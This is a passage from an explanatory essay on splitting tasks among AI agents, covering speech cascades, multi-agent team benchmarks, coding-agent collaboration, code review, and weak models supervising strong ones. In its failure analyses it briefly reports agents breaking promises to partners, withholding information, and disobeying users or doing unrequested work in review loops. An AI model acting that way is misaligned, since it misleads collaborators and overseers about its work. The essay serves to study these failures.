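With a cascade, a developer can replace one model and see what changes. Papi and colleagues combined four transcribers with three translators. The table shows translation quality on online videos, some with background noise, and a gender gap on sentences that make a person's gender clear. The gap is the percentage difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women. A positive number means the system did better for men, and zero is best.

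| Transcriber | Quality with Aya | Quality with Gemma3 | Quality with Tower+ | Gender gap with Aya | Gender gap with Gemma3 | Gender gap with Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 66.2 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| Canary | 66.1 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 |
| OWSM | 53.7 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 |
| Seamless | 36.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 |

On the videos, changing the transcriber moved the score by up to 30 points, while changing the translator moved it by less than 3. Changing the translator moved the gender gap by about 30 points, while changing the transcriber hardly affected it. A developer whose cascade of Seamless and Gemma3 has both problems therefore knows to replace Seamless to improve the video score and Gemma3 to reduce the gender gap. Phi-4-Multimodal, a speech language model, had a gender gap of 65.8, but it has no separate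 translator to replace.

The same approach works for a single error. A person can correct the transcript and run the translator again. If the translation is now right, the transcriber caused the error. If it is still wrong, the cause is either the translator or something that even a correct transcript leaves out, such as the stress in the sentence about the shop.

The two checks also need different skills. An English speaker who knows no German can compare the recording with the transcript, and a translator can then compare the transcript with the German text without listening to the recording. Checking a direct translation requires either someone who can follow the English recording and read the German text, or a new transcript made for the check.

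If a developer asks a direct model to write a transcript alongside its translation, that transcript gives a reviewer less assurance than one from a cascade. In a cascade, the transcript is all the translator receives about what the speaker said. A direct model still has the audio, so its translation might not depend on the transcript it wrote. Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied this problem, known as faithfulness, in written reasoning.

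## One agent against teams of agents on the same tasks

In a speech cascade, the developer decides once how to split the task, and every recording passes through the same two models. An agent that searches the web or operates software can't plan all its steps in advance, so a team of agents often has to divide the task while working on it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared teams with single agents on six benchmarks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and gave every design the same tools and task instructions.

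One design was a single agent that did the whole task in one context. The other four were teams, each with three working agents:

- In an independent team, the agents attempt the task separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate the task for three rounds and try to agree.
- In a centralised team, an additional agent, the orchestrator, divides the task among the others, checks what they return and combines it.
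- In a hybrid team, there is also an orchestrator, but the other agents can send each other some messages directly.

The centralised team comes closest to splitting a task into checkable pieces, because the orchestrator receives them separately and can inspect each one. Independent and decentralised teams mainly put several agents on the same problem.

### Results on six kinds of task

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

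| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (+80.8%) | Centralised, 63.1 (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55 (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 (+0.2%) | Decentralised, 34.7 (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21 (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 (−1.2%) | Decentralised, 66.4 (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56 (−11%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 (−50.3%) | Hybrid, 34.6 (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0 (−70.0%) |
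| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 (−3.1%) | Hybrid, 51.1 (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4 (−14.9%) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 (−19.2%) | Independent, 35.0 (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8 (−19.2%) |

The relative changes make some differences look larger than they are. The 80.8% gain on financial analysis is 28 percentage points, but the 9.2% gain on web research is 3 points. The last two benchmarks used just 20 tasks per combination of model and design, so a single model's score on them could easily be off by 20 points.

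The financial questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each. In a run that Kim and colleagues describe, the single agent searched the news and company filings one source after another and didn't cover enough of them. In the centralised team, one agent took the news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations. Each agent could work without knowing what the others had found, and the orchestrator then combined their results.

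The division may explain only part of the gain. The independent team had no orchestrator and no separate pieces, but it scored about 55%, achieving 20 of the 28 points of gain. Three searches probably found more than one search would, whoever planned them. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the scores Kim and colleagues give for the centralised team with each company's models would average about 72%, not 63%.

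### Why dividing the planning task hurts

In the planning benchmark, an agent must craft a particular item in Minecraft from an inventory of materials. It has to find the recipe, place the right materials in the right cells of a grid, and craft any intermediate items in a workable order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe (six pieces of diorite in two rows of three), moved the diorite into the grid and crafted the wall.

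A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. Kim and colleagues conclude that the team used its budget on messages about a task that took three steps.

Crafting an item with intermediate steps is also hard to divide among agents because each step uses up materials. Suppose an agent has five planks and must make a pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. Two planks make four sticks, so there is just enough wood. If another agent is assigned to make sticks and turns four planks into eight sticks, it has followed the recipe correctly, but only one plank is left and the pickaxe can't be made. A reviewer who checks only the stick-making would find nothing wrong.

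Messages between agents can't explain the whole loss, because the independent teams exchanged none and did worst. Another likely cause is that each agent in a team had fewer turns. The single agent had up to ten in a row, while agents in the centralised and decentralised teams had three per round. Three turns are enough to make a diorite wall if nothing goes wrong, but not to recover from a mistake or follow a longer recipe. Ought's relay also did worse because its turns were too short.

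### Whether the computation was equal

Kim and colleagues say that they gave all designs the same total computation, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Other figures in their paper are hard to reconcile with this. A centralised team could use up to 45 turns (three agents, three turns each, five rounds), not counting the orchestrator's, and the single agent up to ten. On average, the team took 27.7 turns and the single agent took 7.2. Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 46.3% and 46.6%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens.

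If the teams did have more computation, the planning result is stronger evidence against splitting, because the teams did worse despite that advantage. The financial result is weaker evidence for splitting, because a single agent with 30 or 40 turns might have covered more sources itself.

### Tools, strong single agents and errors that spread

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score on the task, and several measures of how a team coordinates. They draw three main conclusions.

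The researchers conclude that teams do worse on tasks with many tools, because coordination leaves each agent too little of the budget to use the tools well. The scores don't clearly support this. The teams did about as well as the single agent on the office tasks, which have 16 tools, the most of any benchmark. The command-line tasks have only two, yet the centralised team lost 19%. The regression also seems to contradict the conclusion. The coefficient for a measure of efficiency multiplied by the number of tools is negative (−0.096). Because the single agent has the highest efficiency, this means that extra tools favour the teams, with everything else equal.

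Their best-known conclusion is that teams stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. This figure comes from two terms in the regression:

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × B

B is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when B is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which is a score of roughly 45%. More agents help below that score and hurt above it, because a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement and the team still has the overhead of coordinating.

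The idea is plausible, but the threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Results from the same benchmark also resemble each other, so 260 combinations provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the term that creates the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The term for the single agent's score remained significant, but it mainly reflects that some tasks are easier for every design, so a developer can't use it to predict when a team will help.

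The threshold did match 94% of 16 model-benchmark pairs on software repair and command-line tasks. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% alone and 45% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60% to 45%. But chance would produce some of this pattern. With only 20 tasks, low single-agent scores are partly bad luck and high ones partly good luck, so a team that is no better or worse than the single agent will often beat a low score and fall short of a high one.

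The third conclusion is that errors spread more when nobody checks them. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in centralised teams. These factors are estimates, based on the record of each run, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination, so they don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's rate. In the regression, the error factor didn't significantly predict scores, alone or in combination with the number of tools.

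The kinds of error are better evidence that a central check helps. Agents working alone failed to use something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. An orchestrator that sees all the results can evidently restore some of the context the workers lack. Letting agents also write to each other, as in hybrid teams, didn't improve on this. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised ones.

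### What the regression can predict

In tests on combinations not used to fit it, the regression explained about 37% of the variation in scores. It also picked the best of the five designs for 87% of these combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model based only on the language model's ability. The regression can predict scores poorly and still rank designs well. For example, if its predictions are 15 points too high for every design on a task, the ranking is still correct.

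Most of the 37% has little to do with teamwork. A much simpler version, which used only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%. The 87% accuracy is more useful, but the combinations left out came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so a developer can't assume it will hold for a new kind of task.

Kim and colleagues also tried the regression on three newer models, using the web research benchmark. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

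| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

The regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, with a score of 56%, and was wrong every time. It extrapolated linearly from the trend that more capable models score higher, and did not account for how much performance the hybrid design loses because of the messages its agents exchange.

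Each row compares designs using the same model, so the scores themselves are informative. With 100 questions, as in the main experiment's benchmark, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 5 points, so GPT-5.2's 3-point gain could be chance. The 14-point gains for the two Gemini models are less likely to be chance, although picking the best of four teams after seeing the scores exaggerates them. The three models had the same score for general ability, so that score didn't predict which would benefit. The Gemini models did worse alone and gained more, as the threshold would suggest.

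### Dividing an agent by role

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, report a large benefit from a different kind of split. Their system operates Android phones and is made by Minitap, where most of the researchers work. One agent divides the user's request into ordered subgoals, another tracks which are complete, and a third records the state of the phone. A fourth decides what to do, and a fifth turns that decision into taps and typing.

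An early version of the five-role system succeeded in 79.4% of runs, with two runs on each of 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that automatically checks the phone's final state. When one agent took over all five roles and kept nearly all the other features, success fell to 53.3%, a loss of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17 to 36). Removing any other single feature, such as the final check that the phone meets the user's request, made no significant difference.

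This is a much more direct test of splitting than a comparison of two unrelated products, but it doesn't equalise computation. The full system typically took 281 seconds per task, while a simple single agent without the other features took 137. Minitap also built its system around five roles, so the single-agent version may have had less careful instructions. Favreau and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the later version that succeeded in 98% of runs, which had many further changes.

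It is also unclear why dividing the roles helped. Favreau and colleagues did this partly to keep plans, screen contents and old actions from crowding a single context. But when they sorted the simple agent's 105 failures, only 12 came from problems of this kind, such as losing track of completed steps. Misread screens caused 31 and repeated failed actions caused 20. Removing the split lost 26 points, or about 47 runs, so a less crowded context probably explains only part of the benefit.

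Unlike factored cognition, this split leaves the deciding agent with most of the context. That agent receives the current subgoal, the screen and a history of the team's decisions and results. When Favreau and colleagues replaced the models in all the other roles with a small, cheap one, success stayed at 79.4%. When they also replaced the deciding agent's model, success fell to 10%. The system still has one strong agent with a broad view of the task, and its helpers do simpler work. A reviewer can check whether the phone reached each subgoal but can't judge each decision in isolation.

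Teams that search for information often divide the work more fully. Su, Xing and colleagues' *MiroFlow* (2026) describes a framework for research tasks in which a main agent writes a plan, gives subtasks to agents that can search, read web pages or write code, and combines their results. The agents put their answers, evidence and warnings in separate fields, which would help a reviewer. But the system also repeats failed calls and can put several agents on one subtask and take a vote, so its high benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of splitting.

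Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system, which reported a 15-fold increase in token use. A company may find that increase worthwhile for valuable questions. But a team's better score is evidence about the effect of splitting only if the single agent had an equal budget.

### Automatic teams against repeated sampling

A team's results also depend on who decides how to divide the work. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six systems that automatically design teams of agents. Some choose a team for each question, and others first use practice questions to search for a good design. They compared these systems with one model that answered each question five times and took the most common answer.

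The researchers compared repeated sampling with teams of agents on difficult science questions, mathematics, software repair and web research, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Repeated sampling was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where some GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro teams did better. GPT-5 with repeated sampling also beat the most elaborate teams of GPT-4o, a weaker model, and used less than half as many tokens.

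Many of the automatic teams hardly divided the work. In one system, DyLAN, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90% with GPT-5. They scored 53.4% with specialist roles and 54.4% when all of them were plain assistants. Seven of the 14 final designs from another system, AFlow, just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than ordinary repeated sampling. A third system, MAS-Zero, designed new teams over five rounds, but its final judge chose an answer from the later rounds less than 15% of the time.

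These failures are good evidence for testing a simple vote before paying for an automatically designed team. They are weaker evidence about splitting tasks, because a system that submits the same question three times doesn't put any subtask in a separate context.

### An expert's split of a stock-price problem

Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore created a task that should suit a team. Each of its 588 problems contains a month of share prices for several companies and a list of several investors' trades. The question is which investor could have reached a given profit or loss first, or last.

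Suppose Ana lost $60 on an earlier sale and still holds 20 shares that she bought at $30. To finish with a profit of $100, she must make $160 on those shares, or $8 each, so the price has to reach $38. It first reaches that price on 14 March. The same calculation for Ben gives 11 March, so Ben is first. Ana's date depends only on her own trades and one company's prices.

The researchers wrote a split that uses this structure. One agent turns the question into a fixed form. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates from that short extract. Ordinary code runs the investors' calculations in parallel and compares the resulting dates.

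| Model | Five attempts and a vote | Best significant gain from an automatic team | Expert's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | +6.0 points at 1.9 times the cost | 96.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | +6.6 points at 5 times the cost | 36.1% |

The expert's split cost about as much as the five attempts. It didn't help GPT-4o, which made too many mistakes finding prices and doing arithmetic. The same split added 39.5 points with GPT-5 and 10 with GPT-OSS, so even a good split needs models that can do the pieces reliably.

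Part of GPT-5's gain may come from the code, which could compare dates without error. A fairer test would let a single GPT-5 agent write and run code too, since a short program could do most of the calculation. The researchers designed the task and the split, and all 588 problems have the same structure, so an expert could work out the split once and reuse it. A developer whose questions differ each time couldn't do this.

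The task is nevertheless a good example of a split that helps both accuracy and checking. A person could confirm Ana's target price of $38 without looking at the other investors or most of the price table. None of the automatic teams found a comparably good split. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' results, where financial research divided well and crafting didn't. There is also a theoretical argument that one agent with the same information should do at least as well as a team, but Anchan and Sen point out that it depends on the agent using a long context perfectly, and the stock-price problems put much irrelevant material in that context.

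### A weaker model in charge of stronger ones

Kim and colleagues also tested centralised teams on web research in which a weaker model divided the task and combined the results of stronger ones, as could happen in scalable oversight. A team of GPT-5 agents led by GPT-5-nano scored 21%, compared with 34% when every agent was GPT-5. A team of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents led by Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 23%, compared with 37% when every agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Claude models, the mixed team scored 42%, but the paper gives both 43% and 32% for the team of strong models, so it isn't clear whether using a weaker leader lowered the score.

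The reverse arrangement, with a strong model in charge of weak workers, did worse still for all three companies, scoring 19% with OpenAI's models, 18% with Google's and 37% with Anthropic's. Strong workers can apparently make up for some poor instructions, but a good plan helps less when the workers can't carry it out. If the tasks are similar enough, a developer who wants a weaker but more trusted model to supervise may therefore do better to have an expert decide in advance how to split them, and use the trusted model only to check the pieces.

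## Software written by several coding agents

The stock-price problems were easy to divide because each investor's result was independent of the others, but the parts of a program usually depend on each other. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025), Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argued that agents writing those parts in parallel produce pieces that don't fit together.

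His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent is assigned the moving background and another the bird. The first misreads its subtask and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two.

Showing both agents the original request might prevent the wrong scenery, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles. The request doesn't specify a style, so each agent chooses one without seeing the other's choice. Yan argues more generally that actions carry unstated decisions. Anyone writing code must decide how to name things, how to handle unusual inputs and which patterns to follow. An interface could list these decisions in advance, but developers often don't notice a decision until they can't continue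 without making it.

Splitting a single edit between two models can also go wrong. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file accordingly. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous. By 2025, most tools had one model decide on the change and make it.

Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works in one continuous context, with another model to condense its history if the task gets too long. He made an exception for helpers that only answer questions, since they don't change the code and their searches stay out of the main agent's context. Anthropic's research system, which the company described a day later, also used its extra agents to read. Yan based his advice on Cognition's trial and error and offered no measurements.

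### Two agents on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss from splitting coding work between two agents. It uses 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task is to add two features that are compatible but tend to touch the same code. In the solo version, one agent gets the descriptions of both features and writes both. In the paired version, each agent gets one description and its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. When they finish, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. A pair succeeds only if every test passes.

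| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 points |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 points |
| All five | 31.9% | 17.1% | 14.8 points |

These percentages come from the number of tasks each model solved. Together, the five models solved 46% fewer tasks. Khatua and colleagues give the loss as 30%, about 50% and 41% in different parts of their paper, and the 41% figure is an average across difficulty levels.

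The features average only 52 changed lines, so they didn't require a team. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice as many as an agent working alone. Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit.

On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, 68.6% with two would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, although the sample is small.

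Messages hardly affected success. Pairs of agents solved 17.1% of tasks when they could communicate and 17.6% when they couldn't, even though some agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. More forgiving ways of merging raised both figures to 27.9%, which removed the advantage of messaging.

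In one failed task, two agents each had to add a setting to the same function in Jinja, a tool for filling in templates. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent's setting controlled whether "CA" and "ca" are treated as the same, which they should be by default. The second agent's setting reversed the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same line of code, so the agents exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent planned for both settings, but it reported the wrong default for the first setting. The first agent had mentioned the right default, but neither agent noticed the difference.

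Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had information about its partner's work but acted as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. In one run, an agent added functions to a file while its partner rewrote a class in the same region. The merge reported no conflicts, but the new functions were gone and the program couldn't load them.

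CooperBench is a demanding test of splitting because Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to conflict. Even their own reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about features in unrelated parts of a program. The pairs of agents also never saw the merged code. Human programmers normally merge their changes, run the tests and fix what broke before they finish, so some of the loss probably comes from leaving out that step. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better.

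### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Other systems give agents fixed roles. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents that act as managers, programmers and testers. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined ChatDev and six other multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Six experts read records of the runs and drew up a list of failure types from what they found. Several of them labelled the same records independently and revised the definitions until they largely agreed, with a final score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the definitions to more records.

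| Group | Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification (42%) | Repeating a step that is already complete | 17% |
| | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 11% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 10% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 3% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | Under 1% |
| Misalignment between agents (37%) | Doing something that doesn't match the stated reasoning | 14% |
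| | Not asking for clarification | 12% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7% |
| | Restarting the conversation without reason | 2% |
| | Withholding important information | 2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | Under 1% |
| Verification (21%) | Ending the task too early | 8% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 7% |
| | Checking incorrectly | 7% |

The shares don't show how many failures come from splitting the work, because the researchers didn't label comparable runs by single agents. A single agent can also repeat a step, drift from the task or act against its own reasoning. Only two types of failure, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, plainly need a second agent, and together they make up about 2% of the failures. Some of the 12% that involve not asking for clarification may also need one.

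*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the failure types (repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations) assume that agents share one process. These three account for about 23% of the failures in the table, but they don't arise in the same form when each agent has its own context. Coding agents in separate workspaces will therefore have a different mix of problems. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a later paper that Cemri also worked on, recommends deriving a list of failure types from each system's own records, because a general list can't reflect that system's tools, roles and subject.

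The verification failures are the most useful part of the list for a developer who splits work so that it can be checked. One ChatDev team wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues clarified the roles in ChatDev, which raised its success rate on a small set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. In another version, work could go back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the reviews were complete. Success rose to 40.6%, but the team still failed on most of the tasks.

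### One writer and a separate reviewer

By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents in its own products. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advised against having many agents write in parallel, but reported that a narrower design worked, in which only one agent writes and the others can research, advise and review.

The clearest case is code review. Cognition, which sells both Devin and the agent that reviews its code, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's code submissions. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Yan gives no figures for false alarms or missed bugs. Devin's first drafts seem to contain many errors, but without those figures, readers can't tell what proportion the review removes.

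Yan also reports that review works best when the reviewer starts without any of the writer's context, which seems to contradict his earlier advice to share as much context as possible. He gives two reasons. First, after hours of work, the writer's context is full of old commands, abandoned ideas and fixed errors, and context degradation makes the writer more likely to miss a detail. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. Second, the reviewer hasn't seen the instructions, so it may question something the writer accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design.

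Missing context does less harm when an agent reviews code than when it writes code, because a reviewer can see the decisions the writer has already made. In the Flappy Bird example, the agent drawing the bird can't see a background that doesn't exist yet, but a reviewer of the finished game can notice that the styles clash. When a writer lacks a fact, the wrong decision goes into the program, where other code may come to depend on it. A reviewer's false alarm doesn't change the program, so someone with more context can dismiss it, and two reviewers can contradict each other without breaking anything.

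The reviewer's comments still have to be sorted, so in Cognition's system Devin compares them with the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions. Yan says that without this step, the two agents can get stuck in a loop, disobey the user or do work nobody requested. The reviewer therefore searches for errors in isolation, but Devin, which has the full context, decides what to do about each one.

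A reviewer who hasn't seen the request will also miss errors that are visible only by comparing the code with it. In the Jinja task, code that treats "CA" and "ca" as different cities is valid, and a reviewer would suspect the default was wrong only after looking at how similar functions behave. A fresh reader also needs enough time, which the players in Ought's relay didn't have when one bad line caused a chain of 41 people to fail.

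Cognition had less success with a small, cheap model that could consult a stronger one. The small model, SWE-1.5, was often poor at identifying when it needed help and what question to send. Cognition got better results by sending the stronger model the entire context with a broad question, such as what to do next. The weaker model still limited the quality of the result, and pairs of strong models did better. The same difficulty arises in scalable oversight if a weak supervisor must decide when to ask for help.

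Devin can also divide a large task among copies of itself, with a manager that assigns the pieces and combines the results. Each copy writes its own part, so there is no longer a single writer. Yan acknowledges that making the results coherent took considerable work. Managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and agents acted as if the others could see the same information they could. What one copy found didn't reach the others unless Cognition built in a way to pass it on.

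### A compiler, a browser and a port

In several large projects in 2026, many agents wrote code at once. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one that Nicholas Carlini ran at Anthropic. Over two weeks, and at a cost of just under $20,000, sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor.

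The agents had no manager and didn't send each other messages. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a shared folder so that the others would choose something else. It then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes and uploaded the result. At first, hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, so each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

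This division failed when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one large task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he could trust. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it didn't, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. This let agents fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also had to test combinations.

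Other problems came from agents that didn't know the whole program. They often wrote code for something the program could already do, and Carlini assigned one agent to remove the duplicates. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones. He added automatic tests to block such changes, but further fixes still often broke things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

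The finished compiler has substantial faults. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. It also uses GCC for a small part of Linux's startup code on one kind of processor, because its own output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini didn't run a single agent on the same budget, so the project shows that a team can do this work, but not whether it does it better than one agent. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, so some of the success is due to the stronger model.

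Cursor, which makes a code editor, had hundreds of agents build a web browser, an arrangement Fortune (2026) compared to a software team. Cursor had first tried a single agent, but the task overwhelmed the agent, according to Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's later account. A team of agents with equal status also failed. ZenML, which collects case studies of AI systems, reports that these agents delayed each other by locking shared work and avoided risky changes.

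The design that worked had a hierarchy. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), planners and sub-planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Carlini's agents also locked their tasks but managed without planners, perhaps because there were only 16 of them and they could already find their tasks from the failing tests.

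The browser's quality is harder to judge. ZenML puts its size at more than a million lines of code and Yan at 200,000, but neither figure measures how many websites the browser displays correctly. Cursor was confident enough in the method to offer long-running agents to customers, which it announced in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026).

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun to the programming language Rust covered more than half a million lines of the original code in 11 days and used about 50 workflows. That is almost 49,000 lines per day, far too many for a person to check line by line during the work.

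A port is easier to divide than a new program because the old code already contains most of the decisions. An agent translating one file can look up how other files use it, and tests of the program's behaviour still apply after the language changes. Rust's compiler adds another check by rejecting many kinds of unsafe memory use. But Rust also has strict rules about which part of a program controls each piece of memory, and the old code doesn't show how to follow them because Bun's original language, Zig, has no such rules. Two agents could each choose a reasonable way to follow Rust's rules and still produce files that don't work together.

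### Whether automatic tests explain the results

Yan replies that demonstrations like the compiler and the browser all share "a simple, verifiable success criterion", which most real software lacks. The Bun port has one too, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

The compiler project supports him in two ways. Progress stopped when the available test covered the whole kernel at once, and resumed when Carlini built one that could check a few files at a time. The compiler is also weakest where the tests measured poorly. It compiles most test programs correctly, but they run slowly, and Carlini rates the compiler's code well below an expert's.

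An automatic test isn't enough, though. Every CooperBench task had tests too, and the pairs still did much worse than single agents. The tests were hidden from the agents, and nobody ran them on the combined code until both agents had finished. Carlini's agents could repeatedly merge their work and test the whole compiler, so they could discover when two changes didn't fit. This may explain much of the difference, although Carlini's agents also used a newer model and had weeks to repair their mistakes. Letting CooperBench pairs see and test the merged code would help settle the question.

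The browser is a weaker example of a task with a simple criterion for success. Web standards specify much of what a browser should do, but Cursor's system still relied on an agent to judge when the work was complete. The compiler didn't come with a ready-made criterion either. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, and a fair estimate of the overhead of splitting would include that time.

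Yan's description of ordinary software also needs some qualification, because many programs have tests that can catch a change that breaks an existing feature. The tests don't check whether a new feature is what the user wanted or whether its design will be easy to extend. A developer could reasonably let several agents work in parallel where tests cover the connections between their parts, and keep a single writer where the design is still open. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports a similar view from Chris Lattner, a leading compiler engineer who reviewed the compiler's code. Lattner expects AI systems to take over much of the rewriting and translating of programs, while design and judgment become more important.

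None of the three projects split the work mainly so that a person could check it. Carlini, who used to look for security flaws in companies' products, worries about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves. He warns that passing the tests rarely means the job is done. The tests also determine what the agents build, since an agent will solve the wrong problem if the test is wrong. A person who has to approve 100,000 lines of code and can't read them all should therefore examine the tests first.

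## Puzzle moves and formal proofs, whose pieces can be stated exactly

The coding agents did worst where their subtasks depended on unwritten decisions. Other subtasks can be stated in full. The right move in a puzzle can depend only on the position and a fixed strategy, and a lemma, a smaller statement used to prove a theorem, lists all its assumptions. Splitting should work best under these conditions, so the performance losses that remain here will be hard to avoid in other tasks.

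### A million moves, one at a time

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

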